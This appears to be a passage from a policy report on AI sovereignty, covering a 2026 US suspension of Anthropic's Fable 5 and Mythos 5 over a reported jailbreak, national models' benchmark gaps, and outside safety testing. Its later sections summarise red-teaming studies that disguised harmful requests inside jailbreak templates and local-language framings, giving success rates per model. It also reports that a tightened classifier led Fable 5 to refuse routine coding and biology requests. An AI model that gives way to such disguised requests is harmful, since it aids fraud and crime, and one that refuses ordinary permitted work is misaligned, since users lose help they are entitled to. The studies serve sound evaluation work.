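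Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said the jailbreak essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied across the industry.

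Anthropic later tested the technique on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, withholding Fable 5 from a Chinese intelligence agency would not have denied the agency this capability.

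The published evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The company says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body in Lutnick's department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

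However, Anthropic itself showed Moussouris the report and is the only source for CAISI's opinion. The government has not published its technical evidence, and it may have had better grounds than the jailbreak, such as proof of the suspected Chinese access.

### What users lost and what they kept

| Model | Effect of the order | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Nobody could use it | 1 July, worldwide |
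| Mythos 5 | Anthropic disabled it for all customers | From 26 June for approved US organisations, later for others |
| Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 | None | – |
| Other American companies' existing models | None | – |
| Open-weight models already downloaded | None | – |

The suspension had a limited effect on ordinary users because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and its predecessors still worked. Companies whose software switched automatically to the newest model had more trouble. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that even moving to an older Claude model could require new checks on data handling, validation and promises to customers.

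Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic had given the Canadian government access to Mythos earlier in June, and the European Commission had recently gained access to the company's latest models. Both would have lost access even if the shutdown had spared Americans. Meanwhile, US officials and company executives said the Pentagon and other American agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

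### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. A source told Reuters that the list had more than 100 organisations, including many of the largest American companies (*US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access, but Fable 5 remained suspended.

Four days later Lutnick posted that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

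Anthropic was already blocking many requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones, and the new classifier blocks even more of them. When Fable 5 refuses a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. After the model returned, some users complained about restrictions on routine coding and basic biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Lutnick's legal authority was doubtful. He had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence. The rule he cited concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, but he applied the restriction to all foreigners. He also used a power over emerging technologies that, according to one export control expert, the department had never used.

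Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that his legal backing was "novel and uncertain". Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers, not the model's weights, and the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can still copy the model's abilities through distillation. But the rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct its source code. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not make access to Fable 5 an export.

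These doubts did not slow the shutdown. When a company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, the models had already been offline for 11 days. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He added that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme, as S&P Global (2026) reports.

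### The allies' response

The European Commission initially said it was assessing the implications, and acknowledged both the models' value for cyberdefence and the "serious cyber security concerns" they raised. Andrea Renda of CEPS told Fortune (2026) that the other six members of the G7 were "quite annoyed and upset" and that the United States was beginning to use AI as a weapon against its traditional allies.

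Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the decision a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). Gomez had a commercial reason to say this, because Cohere offers an alternative to American models.

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, with the models still offline. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that the leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use advanced American models despite the ban (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). President Macron told reporters that wider access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. He expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress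 on broadening access*).

Under Trump's order of 2 June, developers and officials were already supposed to pick "trusted partners" for early access to new models. The allies were in effect asking to join a list that the US government would control.

They have not received a public answer. In August the administration finished its framework for the voluntary scheme but decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the thresholds for including a model and the list of trusted partners are secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could qualify.

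Access has returned case by case. On 1 July a Commission spokesman said the EU wanted to step up talks with Anthropic about Mythos and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). This was about ten weeks after the controls ended, but the suspension may not explain the whole delay because Anthropic also limits who can use the model.

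There is little sign that the suspension changed any ally's spending or laws. Bitter (2026) argues in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that it accelerated a move towards technological independence, and names the EU's InvestAI and France's PROQCIMA among the programmes in that move. But both began before the suspension, InvestAI in February 2025 and PROQCIMA, a quantum computing programme, in 2024. The European Commission had also proposed its cloud bill nine days before Lutnick's letter.

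Some allies moved closer to the United States. On 25 and 26 June, before the controls ended, the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. In Axios's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a Cohere executive said governments had decided to work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Such a policy would take years to appear in budgets, so the suspension may have had a larger effect than it has so far appeared.

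### Two readings of the same event

On one reading, the government did what a safety regulator should do. Anthropic had publicly released a model with exceptional hacking abilities, relying on safeguards to contain them, and a credible partner reported a way around those safeguards. Officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before compelling one, and they allowed the model back once Anthropic had blocked the technique. Anthropic itself believes governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, although it wants a transparent legal process for doing so.

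On the other reading, the episode shows how little control foreign users have. A government they did not elect ended their access within hours, over a dispute that did not involve them. They had no published standard and no appeal process of their own. Even members of Congress did not know the rules, and in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick what evidence he had used, what would persuade him to lift the controls and who would decide.

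Both readings can be right because the first is about the reasons for the order and the second is about the people it affected. A good reason makes a cut-off easier to accept but doesn't give the customer any more control. The Canadian government would have lost Mythos just as quickly if Fable 5 had been extremely dangerous.

The order restricted access by nationality, which weakens the case that its purpose was safety. An American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, while an allied cybersecurity agency could not. Restricting by nationality makes more sense if the main worry was foreign espionage, but Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries, and Lutnick could have exempted allies from the start.

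With a published standard, officials could have shown why this jailbreak justified a recall, and foreign customers could have estimated the chance of another. Anthropic is drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak's score would depend on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score very low on added capability. But a company has an interest in giving its own flaws low scores, so someone else would need to apply the standard.

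### What three weeks can tell us about a longer cut-off

The suspension is good evidence that an American order can remove a hosted model worldwide on the day it arrives, even if the order's legal basis is weak. It also suggests that American organisations would get access back before foreign ones, since Lutnick approved them first.

It is much weaker evidence about the damage from a long cut-off, because good substitutes were available and nobody had relied on Fable 5 for more than three days. Suppose the best substitute is $d$ months behind the lost model, and its users fall another month behind for every month the cut-off lasts. Their total lag over $T$ months, adding up how far behind they are at each moment, is

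$$dT + \frac{T^2}{2}.$$

With $d = 3$, a 19-day cut-off gives a total of about 2, while a year gives 108. The year is 19 times as long but about 50 times as harmful on this measure. The formula assumes that users can't get any newer model, whereas in June customers lost two models from one company. A complete cut-off would happen only if an order covered every leading American developer and no foreign supplier could fill the gap.

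The suspension's quick end may not be typical either. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so American companies lost Fable 5 too, which gave many of them a reason to lobby for its return. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and review what those users can access. If developers build nationality checks into their services, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and there would be less pressure in Washington to end it.

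## Whether sovereignty rules lead states to weaker models

The June suspension gave governments an obvious reason to tell ministries to use a model built at home. Such a rule makes public services worse only if the national model is weaker than foreign ones, officials have to use it, and they would otherwise have used something better. National models are clearly weaker on general tests. It is less clear how often rules force officials to use them, and there is very little evidence on what they would have used instead.

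### How far behind national models are

The company Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index covers knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and may not apply directly to every use. August 2026 is the best month for a comparison because the company had just tested the main Korean models.

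| Model | Country | Score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 63 |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | 47 |
| Solar Pro 4 | South Korea | 42 |
| Solar Open 2 | South Korea | 37 |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | South Korea | 31 |

South Korea's best model scored 16 points below Claude Opus 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked first. Kim (2026), in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*, gives the scores for the four models in South Korea's state project and reports that Motif 3 came tenth among all language models and fourth among open-weight ones. The remaining model, Solar Pro 4, is also from Upstage. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) reports that Solar Pro 4 and Motif 3 had the highest scores of any models from outside the United States and China. Artificial Analysis called South Korea a "solid" third in the world, mainly because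 it has several competitive developers.

Motif 3 has three-quarters of Claude's score, but it can't necessarily do three-quarters of Claude's work, because these scores aren't proportional to usefulness.

Other national models have scored lower, though on different versions of the index. India's Sarvam 105B scored 18 in April, when the best American models were above 50, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). The company's earlier model, Sarvam-M, was built on a French model and scored 8. K2 Horizon, which the UAE's Institute of Foundation Models released in September, scores 31, above the median of 18 for large open-weight models (Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*).

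France's best model, Mistral Large 4, scored 26 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. This score isn't comparable with Motif's 47, because Artificial Analysis made the tests harder between the two. A preview version of Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on an earlier version of the index and 25 on the November one. On the earlier version, the preview beat GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, by four points. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon highest among other developers' models.

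The total also hides large differences between tasks. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, breaks down the score of Mistral Large 4 into 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A ministry that mostly drafts letters and summarises documents would care much more about the knowledge work score than the science score.

### The models anyone can download

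Chinese models are much closer to the American ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5 in July, at about a third of the cost per task. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost closed.

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. This is compatible with Stanford's conclusion, since a lead of several months can make little difference to scores on a test that all the top models do well on. Epoch also found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January.

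A government with enough chips can therefore run a model only a few months behind the frontier without building one itself. In mid-June, while Fable 5 was offline, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 as the best available model, with 56 points. The best open-weight models, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, each scored 44.

How much performance a state loses under a sovereignty rule depends heavily on which test of sovereignty the rule applies. A ministry that only has to pass the jurisdiction test can run DeepSeek on its own machines, which in mid-June meant giving up 12 points. If it also had to pass the provenance test with an Indian or Korean model, it would usually give up much more. A government may still have good reasons to avoid a Chinese model, such as censorship or the risk of a backdoor, but it should weigh them against the lost performance.

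### Tests in local languages

The Intelligence Index is a poor guide to how well a model writes Korean or understands Thai law. National models have had some success on such tasks, as the results from Brazil, Albania and Bulgaria show. But a broader comparison, *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), was much less favourable to them.

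Researchers at Seoul National University gave ten models 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages. They took the questions from sources such as citizenship, school and civil service exams, and averaged each model's accuracy over five runs.

| Language | National model | Its accuracy | Accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Thai | Typhoon | 45.8% | 72.7% |
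| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3% | 81.7% |

The Thai model did slightly worse on the Thai questions than the Korean model, which got 46.7%. A Swedish model for the Nordic languages also did far worse than GPT-4o, Mistral and Qwen on questions about Norway.

Only the Chinese model, Qwen, beat GPT-4o in its own language, and its 3.7-point lead could be due to chance. With 100 to 227 questions, the difference between two scores near 85% has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points. The Korean and Thai gaps are too large to be due to chance.

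Local training seemed to help. HyperClovaX beat Mistral-123B by more than 14 points in Korean and Qwen2-72B by almost 16, but local training didn't help enough to outweigh GPT-4o's greater general ability. BgGPT's results fit the same pattern, since it did best against models of its own size.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Typhoon has only 8 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of today's gap. Knowing which holidays people celebrated in the Joseon dynasty is also a different skill from writing a clear letter to a Korean pensioner. For most languages, nobody has published a recent comparison of national and frontier models on the work that public bodies actually do.

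South Korea's own contest comes closest to showing that sovereignty rules lead a state to weaker models. In the second evaluation, the international Intelligence Index counted for 25 of the 100 points, a confidential benchmark from a Korean government agency for 15, expert ratings for 35 and user ratings for 25. The ministry eliminated Motif, which the government had already funded, although Motif had scored 10 to 16 points higher on the index than the three models that stayed. Experts and users may have noticed real weaknesses that the index missed, or they may have preferred a familiar style.

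### What a European gigafactory could train

A shortage of computing power is one reason national models are behind. The European Union wants to reduce that shortage with "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 accelerators each. The number of operations that such a site can put into training a model is

$$N \times s \times u \times t,$$

where $N$ is the number of accelerators, $s$ is the number of operations each can do per second, $u$ is the share of that speed the training run actually achieves, and $t$ is the time in seconds. With 100,000 accelerators, $10^{15}$ operations per second, 40% utilisation and 100 days, this gives

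$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^6 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{26}.$$

A speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second is about right for Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The B200, from the Blackwell generation, does about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have traditionally used for training. The table compares the result with outside estimates for two American models.

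| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about $2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| A tenth of a gigafactory with B200s, for 100 days | $7.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
| A whole gigafactory with H100s, for 100 days | $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about $5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| A whole gigafactory with B200s, for 100 days | $7.8 \times 10^{26}$ |

A single gigafactory could therefore train a model on the scale of the largest known runs of 2025. Using 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work could as much as double the total. Leading developers mostly keep their figures secret, so it is hard to say how far their 2026 runs exceed this scale.

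A gigafactory with B200s could supply the 2 million chip-hours used for Solar Open 2 in 20 hours. It would have the computing power of about 225,000 H100s, almost three times what the G7 countries other than the United States had combined in October 2025. But that would be only about 1% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026.

The estimate is generous because a public facility has to serve many users. If start-ups, universities and several national projects share the machine, the largest training run may get a tenth of its capacity, which would be more compute than GPT-4 used but far less than Grok 4 used. Frontier runs are also growing. If they quadruple in size every year, a site that matches them on opening day could supply only a sixteenth of the compute they need two years later.

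Cost is less of an obstacle to an ordinary national model than to a frontier one. Using the whole site for a hundred days takes 240 million accelerator-hours, which would cost $600 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, compared with $5 million for Solar Open 2. Neither figure includes staff, data, failed runs or the many smaller experiments developers run first. Building the site costs even more. The EU hopes to raise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories, or about €4 billion each.

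Some strong models seem to have been cheap to train. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a CNBC report in which a source said China's Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train. CNBC could not verify the figure, which may leave out a lot of earlier work. But if it is roughly right, a lack of money for the final training run can't explain most of the gap between Chinese and other national models. Experienced engineers and good training data probably matter as much as money.

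### Which rules are binding

Governments announce far more sovereignty measures than they make binding. A mandate to use domestic products, or a ban on foreign ones, can force an agency to accept a much weaker model. A procurement preference for domestic products limits the damage, because a sufficiently better foreign product can still win the contract. A subsidy to a domestic developer doesn't oblige anyone to use its model.

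| Place | Measure | What it requires of public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Presidential decree 166 (2022) | No foreign software in important critical infrastructure since January 2025 |
| China | Interim rules on generative AI (2023) | Nothing specific to them, but public AI services with influence over opinion must pass a security assessment and register |
| India | Make in India procurement order (2017) | A preference for suppliers with enough local content |
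| European Union | Cloud and AI Development Act | Nothing yet, as it is still a bill |
| South Korea | Sovereign AI Foundation Model project | Nothing, as it supports developers |

None of these measures requires officials to use a particular model. Russia's decree comes closest, since an agency that can't use foreign software has to choose a domestic product or go without. Under India's order, if a foreign supplier makes the lowest bid, a local supplier within 20% of it can usually win some or all of the contract by matching the price. The government then pays no more than the lowest bid, but the quality of what it buys depends on the minimum standards in the tender.

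The EU's bill would create only a mild preference for European technology. The credit, with a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120, could decide a close contest but would not make a far worse bid win.

President Macron wants a stronger preference for European technology. At a summit in Paris in November 2025, CSET reports, he said that China had "a Chinese exclusivity", the United States had "a US preference" and Europe had "a non-European preference de facto". He was arguing for a policy, not describing the law neutrally, but he was right about the United States. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to use as much American-made AI as possible. American agencies lose little by this because the best models are American, but a French agency told to favor French models would give up a lot of capability.

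Some rules exclude foreign models without promoting a national one. In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices, which left their officials free to use American models. India's finance ministry went further and told staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices, to keep government data confidential. No Indian model was nearly as capable as either at the time, so the rule probably left many officials without AI.

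### What public bodies use

The UAE is one of the clearest examples of a government using a national model. Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* reports that the state-backed Falcon H1 is part of TAMM, an app for public services. The index ranks Falcon H1 first in the world, but its criteria include government-affiliated ownership and coverage of Arabic dialects, so a model can rank first and still be much weaker than Claude. The report doesn't state how many of TAMM's requests Falcon H1 answers.

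Several of the UAE's neighbours have no finished national model that they could require people to use. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, Kuwait, Jordan and Bahrain were still planning theirs in mid-2026, and Iraq was developing one. Iran, which American sanctions cut off from most commercial services, relied mainly on adapted open-source models.

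India pays for national models but still depends on American infrastructure. Sacra's *From Infrastructure to Intelligence Sovereignty*, a piece of investment research, lists three important public systems that run on Amazon's cloud: CoWIN for vaccinations, DigiYatra for airport checks and DigiLocker for official documents. Agencies could choose differently for models than for clouds, but these examples suggest that India's government has used foreign services that work despite wanting self-reliance.

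Singapore is even more explicit about mixing suppliers. It funds SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, runs a national AI programme with Google Cloud, and hosts Alibaba data centres. AI Singapore builds SEA-LION on foreign open-weight models and can switch to a better base model when one comes out, so SEA-LION need not fall further and further behind.

European governments use both too. Mistral sells models that customers can run on their own premises, and in August 2026 it announced that it would offer computing within a customer's region. Its platform also includes GLM-5.2, so a European agency that chose Mistral for independence could end up using a Chinese model. The EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, which has no real European equivalent.

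Rules about where a model runs may benefit China more than domestic developers. CSET notes that Zhipu AI, the company behind GLM-5.2, markets "sovereign" systems to foreign governments that combine its models with hardware on the customer's premises. A ministry that has to keep its data in the country might well prefer such a system to a weak national model.

### What officials would have used otherwise

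Even a strict sovereignty rule does no harm if officials would have used the national model or an equally weak foreign one without it. CSET argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly "can outweigh" the pursuit of sovereignty. If so, most governments would drop or bend their rules rather than accept a much worse model. The behaviour of India and Singapore fits this, but CSET presents its claim as part of a framework and did not measure it.

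The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) makes a similar claim, that the most successful countries choose layer by layer what to build and what to import. It presents no data either. Successful countries may simply have more freedom to choose.

Tanner and colleagues warn that domestic systems may not match foreign ones in performance or security, and that countries may end up with investments they hardly use. The second problem would limit the harm from the first. If civil servants ignore the national model and keep using a foreign one, the government has wasted its money but has not made its services worse.

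The size of the loss depends on the alternative. In the earlier example of a benefits office, moving a million questions a year from a foreign model with a 2% error rate to a national one with a 5% rate added 30,000 errors. But suppose that, without the rule, the office would have sent 40% of the questions to the foreign model, 40% to an open-weight model with a 4% error rate, and 20% to clerks who make mistakes 6% of the time. The average error rate would then have been

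$$0.4 \times 2\% + 0.4 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 6\% = 3.6\%,$$

and the rule would add only 14,000 errors. If the office would otherwise have used only clerks, the national model would reduce errors by 10,000.

Comparing a national model with the newest American one tends to exaggerate the harm done by sovereignty rules, because few ministries use the newest model. Epoch found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of its index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. A government contract can easily take longer than that to negotiate. However, many hosted services upgrade their models automatically, so a customer who signed for last year's model may already be using this year's.

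Keeping both kinds of model usually makes more sense than requiring the national one. In June, customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 and lose only 4 points on the index for 19 days. On the same scores, a government that refused to use any hosted American model would have been 16 points behind while Fable 5 was available and 12 points behind during the suspension. A government that used American models but kept an open-weight one as a backup would have dropped to the open-weight model's score only in a complete American cut-off. If a cut-off is the only concern, the weaker model is better kept in reserve. The case for using the domestic model every day is stronger where the data are so sensitive that no foreign company should see them.

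A backup model only works if staff practise using it and someone maintains it. Some of the regular work could therefore go to the backup, perhaps the simple questions that both models answer about equally well.

To show that a rule led a government to use a weaker model, researchers would need to know which models an agency used before and after the rule took effect, and how well each did on the agency's own work. They would also need to compare the agency with a similar one not subject to the rule, because models change so fast that a before-and-after comparison could mislead. They could not rely on contracts alone, because an official with a poor national model at work may be using ChatGPT on a private phone. That would make the rule look effective while moving sensitive data somewhere less secure.

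The EU could provide a good test if its cloud bill passes. Member states will probably assign different assurance levels to similar work, so one country's job centres might be free to use a hosted American model while a neighbour's are not. The bill allows an exception when no adequate service is available. If both countries published their error rates and how often they used this exception, researchers could estimate how much the stricter rule had reduced accuracy. Frequent use of the exception would mean that agencies were avoiding the rule instead of accepting a weaker model.

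## How well national models are tested for safety

National models' scores on coding and general knowledge are easy to find, but it is much harder to find out whether the models would help with harmful requests, such as forging a property record in Korean. Outside researchers have started to test this, and most of the national models they tested have done badly, as have some leading American ones. Outsiders know less about developers' own tests, because few developers publish what they test and the best-known comparison of their practices leaves out most national projects.

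### Jailbreaking nine models

Chae and colleagues, who found that most national models scored below GPT-4o on exam questions, also tested how easily a user could get the models to do harm. They wrote ten harmful requests on topics such as crime, self-harm and hate speech, including one that asked how to exploit elderly people financially without getting caught. They sent each request to the models both as written and inside 75 jailbreak templates from a tool called GPTFuzzer, which made 750 disguised requests per model.

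| Model | Developer's country | Plain requests that worked | Disguised requests that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | United States | 1 of 10 | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | 0 of 10 | 15.6% |
| Typhoon, built on Llama 3 8B | Thailand | 1 of 10 | 34.0% |
| Nordic model, built on Llama 3 8B | Sweden | 5 of 10 | 70.8% |
| Exaone 3 7.8B | South Korea | 1 of 10 | 36.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | China | 0 of 10 | 32.3% |
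| Qwen2 72B | China | 0 of 10 | 61.5% |
| Ministral 8B | France | 2 of 10 | 73.6% |
| Mistral 123B | France | 2 of 10 | 56.8% |

Every national model did worse than both of Meta's models on the disguised requests. Typhoon and the Nordic model are the most informative cases because both were built on Llama 3 8B, so neither size nor the age of the base model can explain the difference. The disguised requests worked more than twice as often on Typhoon as on Llama 3 8B, and four and a half times as often on the Nordic model.

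The likely reason is that further training weakens a model's refusals, as earlier research had found. Alternatively, the national teams may have started from a version of the base model without safety training and added too little of their own. Either way, a team that adapts a foreign model can't assume that the original safeguards will carry over. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either model.

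Size doesn't explain the other results either. The larger Mistral model did better than the smaller one, the larger Qwen model did much worse, and the two Llama models did about equally well. The models are all about the same age, so age probably explains little of the difference between them.

Llama is the only foreign baseline in the jailbreak results, which leave out GPT-4o and South Korea's HyperClovaX even though both were in the cultural tests. The harmful requests the paper lists are in English, so the results don't show how Typhoon would respond to the same requests in Thai.

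The researchers also asked 15 native speakers to rate the models' answers to questions about local customs on a scale of 1 to 5. On cultural fit, HyperClovaX scored 4.3 in Korean against GPT-4o's 4.8, Typhoon scored 3.0 in Thai against 4.0, and the Nordic model scored 1.8 in Norwegian against 5.0. With so few raters for each language, only the Norwegian gap is large enough to mean much.

### A larger test in ten countries

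*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, with newer models and attacks written in local languages. It covers tests of ten frontier models in ten countries, and of 27 national models in all of those countries except the United States.

For each country, AI models proposed harms that fit local institutions, and two native speakers chose the best. In South Korea, one harm was fraud involving *jeonse*, a system where tenants pay a large deposit instead of monthly rent. Another AI model then disguised each request, for instance as a professor's message asking for research data. The researchers kept only attacks that had worked on one of three test models, which left 450 per country.

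A separate set of 100 scenarios per country tested whether models notice cultural problems that the user hasn't asked about. In one Turkish scenario, a user asking for help with something else mentions in passing that they plan to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful.

The table compares some national models with foreign ones on the same country's tests. An attack counts as successful even if the model gives only partial help.

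| Country | Model | Attacks that worked | Irrelevant or incoherent answers | Cultural problems noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 3 | 98.2% | about 0% | 11.0% |
| France | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | about 0% | 72.0% |
| South Korea | A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | 90.0% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| South Korea | K-EXAONE (LG) | 45.6% | 3.6% | 30.0% |
| South Korea | Solar Open (Upstage) | 32.0% | 33.1% | 23.2% |
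| South Korea | GPT-5.4 | 45.3% | about 0% | 75.0% |
| South Korea | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.1% | about 0% | 88.0% |
| India | Sarvam-105B | 34.7% | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| India | GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | about 0% | 63.0% |
| India | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.8% | about 0% | 58.0% |

Attacks worked on the 27 national models about 62% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the frontier models in the same nine countries. The frontier group includes Mistral Large 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which are arguably national models too. Attacks on the seven frontier models without downloadable weights, all American, worked 34% of the time on average across all ten countries.

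These results support the main finding of Chae and colleagues, but a model's developer seems to matter more than its country of origin. Llama was the safest family in the earlier study, yet attacks on its successor, Llama 4 Maverick, succeeded 92% of the time, so an American model is not necessarily safe. Sarvam-105B resisted attacks in Hindi better than GPT-5.4 did. Attacks on Qwen3.5 succeeded 18.1% of the time on average, a lower rate than for any OpenAI or Google model in the test.

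Model size made little difference to how often jailbreaks worked. They succeeded in about 61% of attempts against the smallest national models, 65% against medium-sized ones and 64% against those with more than 50 billion parameters. Weak safety training is a more plausible explanation for these failures than a lack of general ability. A.X K1 scored 82.4% on a Korean general knowledge test, close to GPT-5.4's 84.6%, but jailbreaks worked on it twice as often. Larger national models were better at detecting cultural problems, with the largest detecting 13.8% and the smallest 1.1%, but even the largest were far behind the best frontier models.

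Some national models looked safe only because they couldn't do what the attacker asked. Attacks on CroissantLLM, a small French model, worked only 8% of the time, which by itself would rank it among the safest models in Europe. But 63% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent, and it scored 21.6% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing.

The frontier models may have had an advantage in this study. Choi and colleagues tested most of them through online services, where developers can add filters, but ran most of the national models directly from their weights. A ministry could add its own filters to a national model, so a finished public service may be safer than the model was in these tests.

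The way the researchers chose attacks probably made OpenAI's and Google's models look worse. They selected the attacks using two OpenAI models and one Google model, and an attack that works on one model is often more likely to work on related models. This could partly explain Sarvam's lead over GPT-5.4.

### Are foreign models safe in local use?

Supporters of national models argue that foreign developers test less in local languages than in English. The results from Choi and colleagues are consistent with this. Attacks on the ten frontier models worked 34.5% of the time in the United States, 52.8% in South Korea and 57.0% in the United Arab Emirates. For Claude Opus 4.6, one of the safest models, the rate was 4.0% in the United States and 21.1% in the UAE. However, each country had its own attacks, and the Emirati ones may have been better.

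Frontier models also missed many cultural problems. They recognised the problem 83% of the time when a user asked about a sensitive custom directly, but only 50% of the time when the same custom came up inside a larger task. So the models often had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it. A developer could probably improve this with better training, without building a new national model.

Government institutes have also tested foreign models in local languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The full set had 699 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, though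 some languages were tested with only part of it.

Native speakers judged whether each answer was acceptable. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Both models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English results. Jailbreaks were the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of them.

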